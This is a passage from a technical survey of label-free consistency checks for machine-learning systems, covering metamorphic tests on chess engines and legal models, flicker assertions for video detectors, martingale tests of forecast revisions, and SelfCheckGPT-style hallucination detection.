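| Monotonic change | The number of people who have ever climbed Everest can't be lower in 2032 than in 2028 | Forecasts for different years that ignore each other | Hard |
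| Addition of parts | The two halves of a shortest route add up to the whole | A mistake in calculating distances | Hard |
| Subset and superset | Every flight under £100 also appears in a list of flights under £200 | A database query with a missing or reversed condition | Hard if the data doesn't change between queries |
| Smooth change over time | A car is close to where it was in the previous video frame | A missed or false detection | Soft |

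Subset and superset relations are useful for systems that turn ordinary questions into database queries. Zheng and colleagues note that such a query can run without an error message and still answer a different question from the one the user asked.

A relation that must hold for one task can be false for another. Replacing "good" with "excellent" in a film review should not change the label from a system that sorts reviews into positive, neutral and negative. But it should probably raise the score from a system that rates how positive a review is. Cho and colleagues make this point about "great" and "superb".

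Relations that seem always to hold can also have exceptions. Fluri and colleagues tested forecasters on the rule that the men's 100 metres world record can't get slower over time. But officials can annul a record, as they did with Ben Johnson's 9.83 seconds after he admitted doping. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that replacing a rook with a queen can't make a position worse for its owner. This is nearly always true, but it fails when Black has only a king, on a8, and White has a king on d6 and a rook on c7, with Black to move. White is winning with the rook. If the rook were a queen, Black would have no legal move but wouldn't be in check, so the game would be a draw.

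Testers could avoid false alarms by choosing very weak relations, but Zheng and colleagues warn that these miss important failures. For example, a tester might require only that a forecaster give different probabilities to an event and its opposite. A forecaster who gives them 70% and 60% would pass this check but fail the stronger requirement that the two probabilities add up to 100%.

### Testing a superhuman chess engine

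No human can reliably mark the evaluations of the best chess engines, but the rules of chess supply relations that a beginner can check. Fluri and colleagues used four of them to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that scores a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win):

- **Forced moves:** if a player has only one legal move, the position is worth the same before and after it.
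- **Recommended moves:** a position's value should barely change after the engine's own choice of best move.
- **Position mirroring:** if White and Black swap positions and turns, the value for the player to move stays the same.
- **Board transformations:** if there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.

For each of the first three checks, they used 400,000 positions from master-level games. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so for board transformations they generated 200,000 random boards with eight pieces each. This table shows how often the engine's scores for equivalent positions differed by more than a given amount:

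| Check | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large differences were rare but could be serious. In one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate of Black's chances fell to 0%.

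The rows aren't directly comparable. For board transformations, Fluri and colleagues applied several changes to each board and recorded the largest difference, which gave the engine more chances to fail. The low rate for position mirroring is probably due in part to the engine's design. Its neural network receives each board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so a mirrored position produces almost the same input.

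Letting the engine search longer made it more consistent, but only slowly. Fluri and colleagues measured search in nodes, the positions an engine examines before it gives a score. Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 nodes to 3,200, cut failures on recommended moves by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the difference. On average, each doubling therefore removed roughly 31% to 47% of the remaining failures.

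Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures. A genetic algorithm can search for them more directly, starting with 1,000 random boards and favouring those whose score changes most when the board is rotated by 180 degrees. It then combines and alters these boards over 20 generations. In a test with the engine searching 1,600 nodes, the algorithm and random sampling each examined 50,000 boards. The algorithm found differences over 0.75 on 0.09% of its boards, compared with 0.01% for random sampling. This ninefold ratio is rough, because 0.01% is only about five boards, and two repeat runs of the algorithm gave 0.2% and 0.08%. The advantage applied only to large differences. Random sampling found differences over 0.05 on 15.0% of boards, compared with 8.9% for the algorithm.

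Whether such differences count as bugs depends on what an engine's score is supposed to be. An earlier study had found many violations in Stockfish, another leading engine, when it looked only ten half-moves ahead. Martin and colleagues repeated the study and found the same violations, but the engine was much more consistent when it searched deeper and the positions came from real games. They traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish examines legal moves, and concluded that this was a feature of its search and not a bug.

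A violation still proves that at least one score differs from the position's true value. But nobody expects a short search to find the true value, so a programmer may have nothing to fix. This objection is weaker when the error affects play, as it did when Leela recommended the losing rook move.

### Testing legal judgments

Legal decisions are also hard to mark, because judges disagree and nobody can find out whether a suspect in jail would have committed another crime if released. Fluri and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to decide whether 1,560 suspects should get bail, using real criminal records collected by the news organization ProPublica. For each suspect, they wrote ten variants with a better or worse record by changing the number of earlier crimes or switching the current charge between a misdemeanour and a felony, which is more serious.

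For 78 suspects, or 5%, the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. The relation is a legal norm rather than a law of logic, but it is hard to think of a good reason to grant bail because of an extra crime. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the rate was fairly low because each record contained only a few facts, which makes it easier for a model to apply a simple rule. A model that did so consistently could pass this check even if the rule were legally wrong.

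They also tested a smaller model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation, using 500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Rewording a random fact changed the prediction only when the model's original estimate was close to 50%. Rewording the fact the model gave the most weight changed 50% of the "no violation" predictions to "violation", and 7% of the "violation" predictions to "no violation". A tester who reworded only random facts would have concluded that the model was very consistent.

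### Passing by never asserting anything

Many relations have the form "if the model asserts A, it must also assert B". A model that never asserts A can't break such a relation, so its success is vacuous. As a remedy, Li and colleagues report two violation rates:

$$\text{global rate} = \frac{\text{groups with a violation}}{\text{all groups}}, \qquad \text{conditional rate} = \frac{\text{groups with a violation}}{\text{groups where the model asserts A}}.$$

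A group is a set of related inputs, such as the same two sentences in both orders. Li and colleagues tested BERT on 100,000 groups of three sentences, using four rules similar to the implication rule in the table of relation types. In about 70% of the groups, no rule applied to the model's answers. The model broke a rule in 4.5% of all groups, or 14.8% of the groups where at least one rule applied.

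One rate can improve while the other worsens. When Li and colleagues used only 5% of the training data, a second round of training lowered BERT's global rate on the symmetry rule for contradictions from 25.3% to 22.1% but raised its conditional rate from 62.4% to 67.1%. The global rate fell because the model predicted a contradiction for fewer pairs, so the rule applied less often. Dividing the global rate by the conditional rate shows that the share of such pairs fell from about 41% to 33%.

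The conditional rate is undefined for a model that never asserts A, so testers should also report how many times the condition held. They can also add inputs built so that the correct label is known without annotation. For example, "It is raining in Paris" and "It is not raining in Paris" contradict each other, so a model that never answers "contradiction" will fail.

Unanswered questions can similarly distort measures of consistency. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to evaluate chess positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. When they reflected boards from left to right, Kimi K2 Turbo looked the most consistent. Its scores for the original and reflected positions differed by an average of 95 centipawns, compared with 181 for GPT-5.1. But the average included only pairs where both positions received an ordinary score, and 109 of Kimi's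 500 pairs lacked at least one answer. When Hu and colleagues counted how many of all 500 pairs had scores within 300 centipawns of each other, Kimi's share was 71.0%, lower than GPT-5.1's 73.2% and DeepSeek Chat's 76.0%.

Missing answers mattered even more for rotated boards without pawns. No model gave consistent scores to more than 10.6% of the pairs. In 1,324 answers, the six models rejected a rotated position as illegal or impossible, although all the positions were legal. In 818 of these answers, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, which was never true. An average over only the answered pairs would have left these mistakes out.

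### Making variants and checking them

Zheng and colleagues divide metamorphic testing into four steps: choosing inputs, transforming them, running the system and checking the relation. The experiments above suggest a fuller procedure:

1. Choose inputs like those the system will meet in use, and write down how the change should affect the correct answer.
2. Make the variants with an ordinary program if the change is exact, such as shuffling answer options. Use a language model for changes such as rewording, but preferably not the model under test.
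3. Confirm that each variant meets the relation's condition, and discard doubtful ones. A person can compare meanings, and a program can check formal rules.
4. Run the original and its variants with the same instructions and settings.
5. Compare the outputs, using a tolerance chosen in advance, and count missing answers separately.
6. Read a sample of the violations to see how many are real errors.

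The third step can be difficult even when the change is exact. Reflecting a chessboard from left to right moves the king to a square from which it can't castle. If a player could castle in the original position, the two boards allow different moves and may have different values. This affected 349 of Hu and colleagues' 500 reflected pairs. They kept a pair only if Stockfish gave both boards nearly the same score, which made large differences in value unlikely. That solution works for testing language models that play chess much worse than Stockfish, but someone testing the strongest available system has no stronger one to screen the pairs with.

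Relations are harder to get right for natural language. Cho and colleagues ran 36 relations on three language models, in about 560,000 tests, and read 967 of the violations. Only 62% were real errors. They sampled evenly across models, tasks and relations, so the share among all violations may differ, but the result shows how common false alarms can be. The most common cause was a faulty transformation. One was meant to add a spelling mistake to "What is the capital of Chile?" but turned "capital" into "apitpul". If a model answers "Santiago" to the original and "I don't know" to the variant, the check reports a violation, even though both replies are reasonable given that the second question barely makes sense.

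An ambiguous question can cause a false alarm even if its wording never changes. If asked how Charles II was related to Charles I, a model might answer "son" in one run and "successor" in another. Both answers are right, but a check that expects a single answer treats them as a conflict. The software that compares answers can also cause false alarms, for example by failing to recognize that two replies both mean "unknown".

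Running the test again doesn't reliably remove these false alarms. If a faulty transformation caused the failure, the question is still flawed in every run, while a model may not repeat a real error. Cho and colleagues repeated the failed tests until each had run ten times. Of the false alarms from faulty transformations, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real errors.

Even careful researchers can miss small changes in meaning when they reword a question. Cho and colleagues treat "What's the tallest building?" and "What's the highest building?" as the same question, but the highest building could be a hut on a mountain. Fluri and colleagues' example of rewording is a pair of questions about banana exports, one asking what will happen "by 2035" and the other "before 2035". Some readers would include 2035 itself only in the first. A forecaster who gives the two questions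 slightly different probabilities may have noticed a difference that the tester missed.

Language models can suggest relations as well as variants, but the relations need checking too. In an early study that Zheng and colleagues describe, ChatGPT proposed relations for nine systems, and many were vague or wrong. A later method had the model check its own proposals and revise them after feedback from experts. For a nuclear-style thermal safety program, this method found all 44 relations that experts had identified and 24 more.

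### Matching relations to errors

A check may miss the error that matters even when its relation is hard and every variant is sound. Chen and colleagues designed each new test to catch a particular bug that might remain even though the first output looked right. One of their examples is a program that searches a sorted list by looking at the middle entry and discarding the half that can't contain the target. The faulty version skips the first entry whenever it moves to the upper half. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it finds 25 correctly every time, so repeating that search doesn't help. Searching for the neighbouring entries, 18 and 40, exposes the bug.

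Testers can ask whether each error they are worried about would break the relation. Suppose a chess engine overvalues bishops by the same amount for both players. Rotating, reflecting or mirroring the board won't reveal this error, because each player still has the same number of bishops. Comparing scores before and after the engine's recommended moves is more likely to reveal it, because the score should fall when the expected advantage fails to appear.

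Rewording a question can't expose an error that the model makes under every phrasing, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital. Asking which country has Canberra as its capital might expose that mistake. In about 27% of Cho and colleagues' tests, the outputs satisfied the relation being tested even though the original answer was wrong.

Fluri and colleagues' bail test varies only the suspect's criminal record. It could therefore reveal a model that counts an extra crime in the suspect's favour, but not one that denies bail because of race. Detecting that bias would require comparing suspects who differ only in race.

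## Checking outputs over time

Some consistency checks compare outputs from different times. A car shouldn't vanish from an object detector's output for a single frame of a video. A forecast shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. A language model shouldn't change its answer about who won the 1966 World Cup because of a software update. But some changes are legitimate, because cars drive away, news arrives, and some questions get new answers. These checks therefore require an estimate of how much change to expect.

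### Model assertions

Many detectors are trained on still photographs and process each video frame separately. *Albireo* (2026), which presents a system for running detectors on small devices, describes the resulting flicker. A detector finds a car, misses it in the next frame because of motion blur, changing light or partial obstruction, and then finds it again.

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, wrote checks for this kind of error. A model assertion is a short program that reads a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score, where zero means no alarm. For sequences, the user supplies three things and the software builds the checks:

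1. **An identification function** groups the outputs that refer to the same thing. For TV news it can use a presenter's name. Cars in traffic video have no names, so the function gives each new box a number and keeps that number for as long as the box persists.
2. **An attributes function** lists what should stay the same for each thing, such as a presenter's hair colour or a vehicle's class.
3. **A duration, $T$,** sets the shortest believable appearance or absence. One change within $T$ seconds is allowed, because a car may drive into view. Two changes within $T$ seconds are a violation.

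If $T$ is one second and a detector loses a car for a tenth of a second, the check raises an alarm because the gap is shorter than $T$. If the detector loses the car for two seconds, the check raises no alarm, because a lorry might have hidden the car.

The right $T$ depends on the task. For a model that classifies heart rhythms, Kang and colleagues used 30 seconds, because European guidelines require at least that much signal to diagnose atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. They left flicker checks out of their driving experiment because two frames a second was too few.

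To measure precision, they examined 50 random alarms from each of six assertions by hand. The last two compare outputs from a single moment.

| Assertion | What triggers it | Alarms where the model's output was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| News | A face changes identity, gender or hair colour within a scene | 100% |
| Heart rhythm | The diagnosis switches and switches back within 30 seconds | 100% |
| Flicker | A vehicle vanishes and soon returns | 96% |
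| Appear | A vehicle appears only briefly | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| Agree | A camera and a laser scanner detect different vehicles | 98% |

In the other flicker and appear alarms, the detector was right and the identification function had linked the boxes wrongly. The perfect scores are uncertain, since a check with a true precision of 94% would get 50 out of 50 about one time in 20. The news clips also came from programmes already known to cause problems. Every case in the sample had raised an alarm, so the figures don't measure how many errors the checks missed.

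The assertions found errors that a check on the model's confidence would miss. Some of the wrong boxes in the traffic video ranked around the 94th percentile for confidence.

### Repairing and retraining

Software can often guess the correct label when it finds a violation. If a vehicle is labeled a car in nine frames and a truck in one, the best guess is "car". If a box is missing, the software can average its position in nearby frames. Kang and colleagues used guesses like these in place of human labels to retrain their traffic detector on 1,000 frames, 750 that had set off the flicker alarm and 250 chosen at random. The detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score out of 100, rose from 34.4 to 49.9. Some of the gain may have come from training on that particular scene, because the detector was originally trained on general photographs and the test video showed the same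 street on a different day. Similar retraining raised a driving detector's score from 10.6 to 14.1 and the heart-rhythm model's accuracy from 70.7% to 72.1%.

A system can also repair flicker while it runs. *Albireo* keeps showing a confirmed object when the detector misses it, but only if the detector had recently detected it with high confidence, and for no more than two frames in a row. A longer limit would cover longer gaps, but would also keep showing cars that had driven away.

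*Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) looks for dips in the detector's score for an object. At its widest settings, the method selects a frame if the object's score is at least 10% lower than in the previous frame and is at least 0.5 in the frames immediately before and after. This can reveal a weakness before the detector loses the object completely.

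### Rules learned from data

Handwritten rules cover only errors that someone has thought of. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, learned rules from existing labels instead. The user names a property, such as a box's volume or an object's speed, and the software estimates how common each value is for each class of object. A speed of 300 miles per hour for a car, for example, is probably a mistake.

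The software scores a track, meaning a series of boxes for one object, by averaging the logarithms of these likelihoods. In one example, a truck has volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres in successive frames and a speed of 2 metres per second. If the likelihoods are 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the score is

$$\frac{\ln 0.37 + \ln 0.39 + \ln 0.21}{3} \approx -1.17.$$

To find a detector's mistakes, a reviewer starts with the least plausible tracks. The plausibility check resembles a tracker's gate, but the expected spread comes from labelled examples instead of a motion model.

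To see what the learned rules added, Kang and colleagues removed every error that the flicker, appear and multibox assertions had caught. They then examined the ten most suspicious remaining tracks in each of five driving scenes, and 82% contained real errors. Choosing detections with borderline confidence instead gave a precision of 42%. Many of the new errors were boxes that persisted through every frame, and so never flickered, but moved or changed size in an unlikely way.

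The same method can find mistakes in human labels. If a detector finds a plausible object over several frames and the labels show nothing there, the labeller may have missed it. In one 15-second scene, the method found 18 of the 24 unlabelled objects. It also found a motorcycle, visible for less than a second, that both the labeller and an expert audit had missed. A rule that flagged every appearance shorter than a second would have treated correct detections of this motorcycle as errors.

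Learned rules flag real but rare objects, such as an unusually large lorry, as suspicious. They can also reproduce mistakes in the labels they were learned from. Researchers found missing labels in 32 of the 46 scenes they checked in a public driving dataset.

### Changes of class

Trackers often match objects only if they have the same class. If a detector labels a vehicle a car in one frame and a van in the next, such a tracker records a car disappearing and a van arriving. The monitor in *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) hides the classes, tracks objects by position and appearance, then restores the classes and compares them.

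The tracker can mix up two vehicles that are close together, so the monitor can check every object within a set distance of the expected position and raise an alarm only if none of them has the old class. A larger distance reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss some real errors. For example, if a detector starts labeling a car as a van, the monitor will miss the change when another car is within that distance.

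When Chen and colleagues altered the class of 180 correctly labelled objects, the monitor caught all 180 and gave two false alarms. They then ran it on a real detector's output from five driving scenes and checked the alarms by hand. Across the scenes, 153 of the 167 class-change alarms were right (92%), as were 486 of the 565 alarms for lost objects (86%). Only the first test measures recall, because the researchers didn't know the total number of errors in the second. The monitor can't catch a van that the detector labels a car in every frame, because its class never changes.

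### Objects missed in every frame

Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, measured how much detectors flicker. For each pair of neighbouring frames, they counted the objects present in both and calculated

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{\text{objects detected in only one of the frames}}{\text{objects present in both frames}}.$$

The consistency of four widely used detectors ranged from 83.2% to 97.1% across 11 videos. Even at 97.1%, a detector with ten people in view at 30 frames a second would gain or lose someone about nine times a second. Correcting the images, such as by compressing or sharpening them, raised consistency by up to 5.1% without reducing accuracy.

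This measurement needs labels showing which person is which in each frame, so it isn't a label-free check. It also counts an object as consistent if the detector misses it twice, so, as Tung and colleagues point out, a detector that finds nothing would be 100% consistent despite being 0% accurate.

Repeated misses are common because their causes tend to last. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that the chance of detecting an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. It therefore gives each object a hidden state, "detectable" or "undetectable", that can change from one frame to the next.

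In this kind of model, a flicker check catches far fewer misses when they persist from frame to frame. Suppose the check flags gaps shorter than 30 frames, or one second of ordinary video. If a detector misses 10% of objects independently in each frame, gaps of 30 frames almost never happen, so the check flags nearly every miss. If instead each miss has a 98% chance of being followed by another in the next frame, the average gap is 50 frames long, and the check flags only about 12% of misses.

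Comparing neighbouring frames can't correct a mistake that the detector makes in all of them. In *Small-Pollinator Detection in Cluttered Field Video*, Onal and Chen (2026) tried to use the five frames before each labelled image to improve an insect detector. The detector's main weakness was telling hoverflies from bees, which look similar. Of 16 hoverfly errors, the earlier frames could have corrected only one, because the detector had usually made the same mistake in them. That test used the detector's training images, so the exact ratio may not apply to new video.

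Another approach is to monitor the detector's internal activity. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, used labelled drives to train a monitor that reads a summary of this activity and recognizes when a laser-based detector has missed at least one object in front of a car. Using four frames instead of one raised the monitor's AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. To catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, it also had to flag 75.9% of the frames without one. About 15% of the test frames had a missed object, so only about 18% of the alarms would be right, compared with about 15% if frames were flagged at random.

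The detector's own confidence did worse than guessing (AUROC 0.436), probably because frames with a missed object tend to be crowded, and a crowded frame is more likely to contain at least one object that the detector is sure about. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that researchers should judge monitors by how many wrong predictions they catch, not by how well they recognize unusual inputs. A detector can easily miss someone on a crowded street, even though such a street is not an unusual input.

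### How much change is genuine

A system that never changes its output has no flicker, so a low flicker count is not necessarily good. The count is more useful alongside an estimate of how often the correct output changes.

Athreya, Melehy and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Recognition of Abdominal Wall Layers During Optical Trocar Entry*, had such an estimate. At the start of keyhole surgery, surgeons may push a tube containing a camera through the wall of the abdomen. The researchers divided the camera's view into 28 sectors and trained a classifier to name the tissue in each one. They compared the classifier's raw output with two smoothed versions. A strict smoother allowed only changes towards deeper tissue, while the full system also used neighbouring sectors and gave weight to the original classification. This table compares the number of label changes in each sector per minute:

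| | Changes per minute | Macro-F1 | Missed arrivals at the abdominal lining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' labels | 5.9 | | |
| Raw classifier | 66.2 | 0.440 | 1.2% |
| Strict smoother | 6.1 | 0.429 | 15.8% |
| Full system | 19.5 | 0.507 | 5.4% |

Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each tissue and averages the results; a perfect score is 1. The strict smoother came closest to the clinicians' rate of change but had the lowest macro-F1. It also missed about one in six arrivals at the lining of the abdominal cavity or deeper tissue, where organs can be injured. When it did detect an arrival, its median timing error was 0.7 seconds, compared with 15.6 seconds for the raw classifier, which usually detected arrivals too early.

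A smoother can match the clinicians' rate of change without making the right changes. In the clinicians' labels, 14.8% of changes went back towards shallower tissue, perhaps because the camera moved, compared with 0.2% for the strict smoother. The clinicians' rate is also a lower limit, because they labelled only selected frames and any changes that reversed between those frames went uncounted. The raw classifier's rate of 66.2 changes a minute is still implausibly high, but these data can't show whether the ideal rate is 6, 10 or 20.

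### Why revisions should be unpredictable

A forecast should change when new evidence arrives, but a rational forecaster can't expect to revise it in a particular direction. Suppose someone gives a bill a 60% chance of becoming law but expects to say 70% tomorrow. Whatever justifies that expectation is already a reason to say 70% today.

The forecaster can still expect to change the number. If a committee votes on the bill tomorrow, the forecast might rise to 80% after a favourable vote and fall to 40% after an unfavourable one. If the two results are equally likely, the average of tomorrow's forecasts is 60%, the same as today's. In symbols, if $p_t$ is the forecast at time $t$,

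$$E[\,p_{t+1} \mid \text{evidence up to time } t\,] = p_t.$$

Nothing known at time $t$, including the current forecast and all earlier revisions, can predict whether the next revision will be up or down on average. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

A well-designed radar tracker uses all the information in earlier measurements to predict a target's next position. Its innovations, the differences between measured and predicted positions, should therefore average zero and show no pattern. If a boat keeps turning up ahead of its predicted position, the tracker's motion model is probably wrong. Similarly, a forecaster who raises most forecasts by two points a day for a month is probably reacting too slowly to the evidence.

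Engineers also check whether innovations are the right size, and there is a similar test for forecasts. For a rational forecaster, the squared revisions up to time $T$ must satisfy

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right] = E\big[\,p_0(1-p_0) - p_T(1-p_T)\,\big].$$

The right-hand side measures the reduction in uncertainty, which can't exceed 0.25 because $p(1-p)$ is largest at 50%. A 10-point revision adds 0.01 to the sum, so a forecaster can't rationally average daily revisions of that size for more than 25 days. Someone whose forecasts still move that much after a month is overreacting to the news.

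Both tests give only weak evidence on a single question, since even a rational forecaster can revise a forecast in the same direction several times in a row. They need many questions, preferably unrelated ones, because one surprising election result could move hundreds of political forecasts together.

Leaving out resolved questions can also create a false alarm. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening within a year, and its chance of happening at any moment stays constant until it does. If it hasn't happened after six months, the forecast should have fallen to 29%. Looking only at open questions would therefore show forecasts falling predictably. But there was also a 29% chance that the event would happen in the first six months, which would raise the forecast to 100%. Including those cases brings the average back to 50%. Trackers have the same problem when engineers average only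 the innovations that passed the gate.

### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether language models revise their beliefs predictably as they reason. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read each step of the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the revisions:

$$b_{\text{posterior}} - b_{\text{prior}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \varepsilon.$$

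The estimate of $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score, which should be close to zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, a pattern He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% gains on average five points more per step than one that starts at 30%.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three tasks: forecasting real events, judging controversial opinions from an online forum, and predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves, with three versions of the instructions. For step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and instructions had a positive score. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Instructions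 to think critically hardly helped, with an average score across the tasks of 0.072, compared with 0.075 without any special instructions. Debate looked better for forecasting, where none of its 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

Forecasting also provided the best evidence that the Martingale Score is related to accuracy. He et al. compared it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. For step-by-step forecasting, combinations with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than that, while those around 0.04 did worse. He et al. did not demonstrate the same link for research papers, which they attribute to noisy acceptance decisions. The opinion questions had no ground truth to test against.

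A positive score suggests that something is wrong but doesn't show which belief is at fault. A model's first answers may be too cautious, so that events it rates at 70% happen 80% of the time and those it rates at 30% happen 20% of the time. Reasoning that corrected these forecasts to 80% and 20% would make them more accurate but also produce a Martingale Score of 0.5. The link with worse Brier scores makes this kind of correction a less likely explanation for He and colleagues' forecasting results, but it remains a possible one for the other tasks.

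Errors in reading the beliefs can also lower the score, because when the judge rates a starting belief too high, the next revision looks too low. If the starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points and the judge's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 5, the errors alone would lower the score by about 0.04, as much as the average score for forecasting. Entrenchment could therefore be stronger than the published scores suggest, and there could be some even when the score is zero.

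A forecaster who never revises gets a perfect score of zero, because every revision is zero. A forecaster who raises every forecast by ten points when revising it also scores zero, because $\beta_0$ captures the constant change and the score uses only $\beta_1$. Reporting $\beta_0$ as well would detect the second forecaster but not the first. The test of squared revisions would not detect the first either, because a forecast that never changes has no revisions and no loss of uncertainty.

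To detect a forecaster that ignores evidence, we have to give it evidence that should change its forecast. For example, if a model learns that a football team has lost its semi-final, the probability it gives that team of winning the tournament must fall to zero. The Martingale Score experiments mainly examined how models change their minds while reasoning, and He et al. leave the response to new outside evidence for future work.

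### Asking again after an update

If a hosted language model answers the same question differently in March and June, there are three possible explanations. The model's output may be partly random, so it might have given both answers on the same day. The provider may have changed the model, its hidden instructions or how it routes requests to different models. Or the world may have changed, so that the question has a new correct answer or the model's searches return new results.

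Three comparisons can separate these causes:

| Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| The same version answers twice from the same documents | Sampling noise |
| The old and new versions answer from the same documents | A change in the model, once sampling noise is subtracted |
| The same version answers from the March documents and then the June documents | The effect of new information, once sampling noise is subtracted |

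The second comparison is easiest if the provider still offers the old version. Otherwise, the tester needs saved copies of the March answers and of the instructions, settings and documents that produced them. It also helps to run the test on a model stored on the tester's own computer, because that model stays the same. If its answers shift too, the problem is probably in the test.

Cho and colleagues repeated their failed tests and found that sampling noise can be surprisingly large. Asking each question once in March and once in June would therefore make even an unchanged model look unstable.

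The solution is to ask each question several times on each date. Let $a$ be the chance that two March answers differ, $b$ the chance that two June answers differ, and $c$ the chance that a March answer differs from a June one. If the model gives answer $i$ with probability $P_i$ in March and $Q_i$ in June, then

$$c - \frac{a+b}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (P_i - Q_i)^2.$$

Subtracting the average disagreement within each month from the disagreement between months gives zero if the model's behaviour on the question hasn't changed, and a positive number if it has. For example, suppose a model answers "yes" 90% of the time in March and 60% of the time in June. A March answer and a June answer disagree 42% of the time. Two March answers disagree 18% of the time and two June answers 48% of the time, an average of 33%. The remaining 9 percentage points come from the change in the model.

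With a limited number of runs, the estimated difference will rarely be exactly zero even if nothing has changed. A tester can shuffle the dates among the answers to each question and recalculate the difference, perhaps a thousand times, to see how large it might be by chance. If the real difference is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, something other than sampling noise is responsible.

If two versions of a model give different answers to a question with a fixed answer, such as who won the 1966 World Cup, at least one of them is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show whether the update made the model better or worse. Suppose the versions disagree on 100 out of 1,000 such questions because the new one has corrected 60 old mistakes and introduced 40 new ones. The check flags all 100 changes, even though accuracy has risen by two percentage points. A tester who looked only at overall accuracy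 would see the improvement but not the 40 new mistakes, which could matter a great deal to someone who relied on those answers.

Asking again can't reveal a mistake that remains after the update, or an answer that has gone out of date. A model without access to search might correctly name a company's chief executive in March and give the same name in June, after that person has resigned. Testers can look for stale answers with questions whose correct answers must change in a known way. For example, a person's age goes up by one on their birthday, so a model that knows the date and gives the same age the day before and the day after is wrong at least once.

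## Checking answers against rewordings and related questions

Testers usually ask a language model all the questions for a check in one sitting, so the facts don't change between answers. The simplest method is to repeat the question. Testers can also reword it or ask about something the first answer implies. A question less closely related to the first can expose more kinds of error, but it is harder to be sure how the correct answers to the two questions relate.

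In most published tests, inconsistent answers are wrong more often than consistent ones, but the size of the difference depends on the dataset. The same method can do little better than guessing on one set of questions and reach an AUROC of nearly 0.9 on another.

### Asking the same question again

A language model chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at a temperature of zero the model picks the most likely word each time. Zheng and colleagues note that differences in hardware and software can change the answer even then.

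Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used this randomness to look for invented facts. They reasoned that a model should keep repeating a fact it has learned, while invented details should differ from one attempt to the next. The most accurate version of their method has three steps:

1. Generate a response at temperature zero, then 20 more responses to the same request at a temperature of 1.
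2. For each sentence in the first response, ask a language model whether each of the other 20 responses supports it.
3. Count "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and average the results.

If 15 of the 20 responses fail to support a sentence saying that a scientist studied in Vienna, the sentence scores 0.75.

To test the method, the researchers had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Human annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. The researchers measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. The method scored 93 out of 100 at finding wrong sentences, while guessing would score 73 because 73% of the sentences were wrong. At finding correct sentences, the method scored 67, compared with 27 for guessing.

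The passages averaged eight sentences, so checking one took 20 extra passages and about 160 yes-or-no judgments. Versions that needed less computation did nearly as well. Replacing the judge with a small model trained to recognize contradictions gave a score of 92.5 for wrong sentences. Finding the word in each sentence that was rarest in the other responses gave 85.6 without a judge.

Manakul and colleagues also replaced the 20 responses with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. This barely changed the score for finding wrong sentences (93.6), but it raised the score from 53 to 65 on a harder task, finding completely invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented.

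In *SelfCheckAgent*, Muhammed, Rabby and Auer (2025) tried newer judges. On the same biographies, GPT-4o raised the score for finding correct sentences from 67 to 75. They also tested the method on GPT-4o's solutions to 998 problems from a mathematics competition, 86% of which were wrong. For finding correct solutions, GPT-4o as judge scored 31 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 57, while guessing would score about 14. The small contradiction model, which had done well on the biographies, scored 87.6 for finding wrong solutions, barely above the 86 that guessing would give.

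### Semantic entropy

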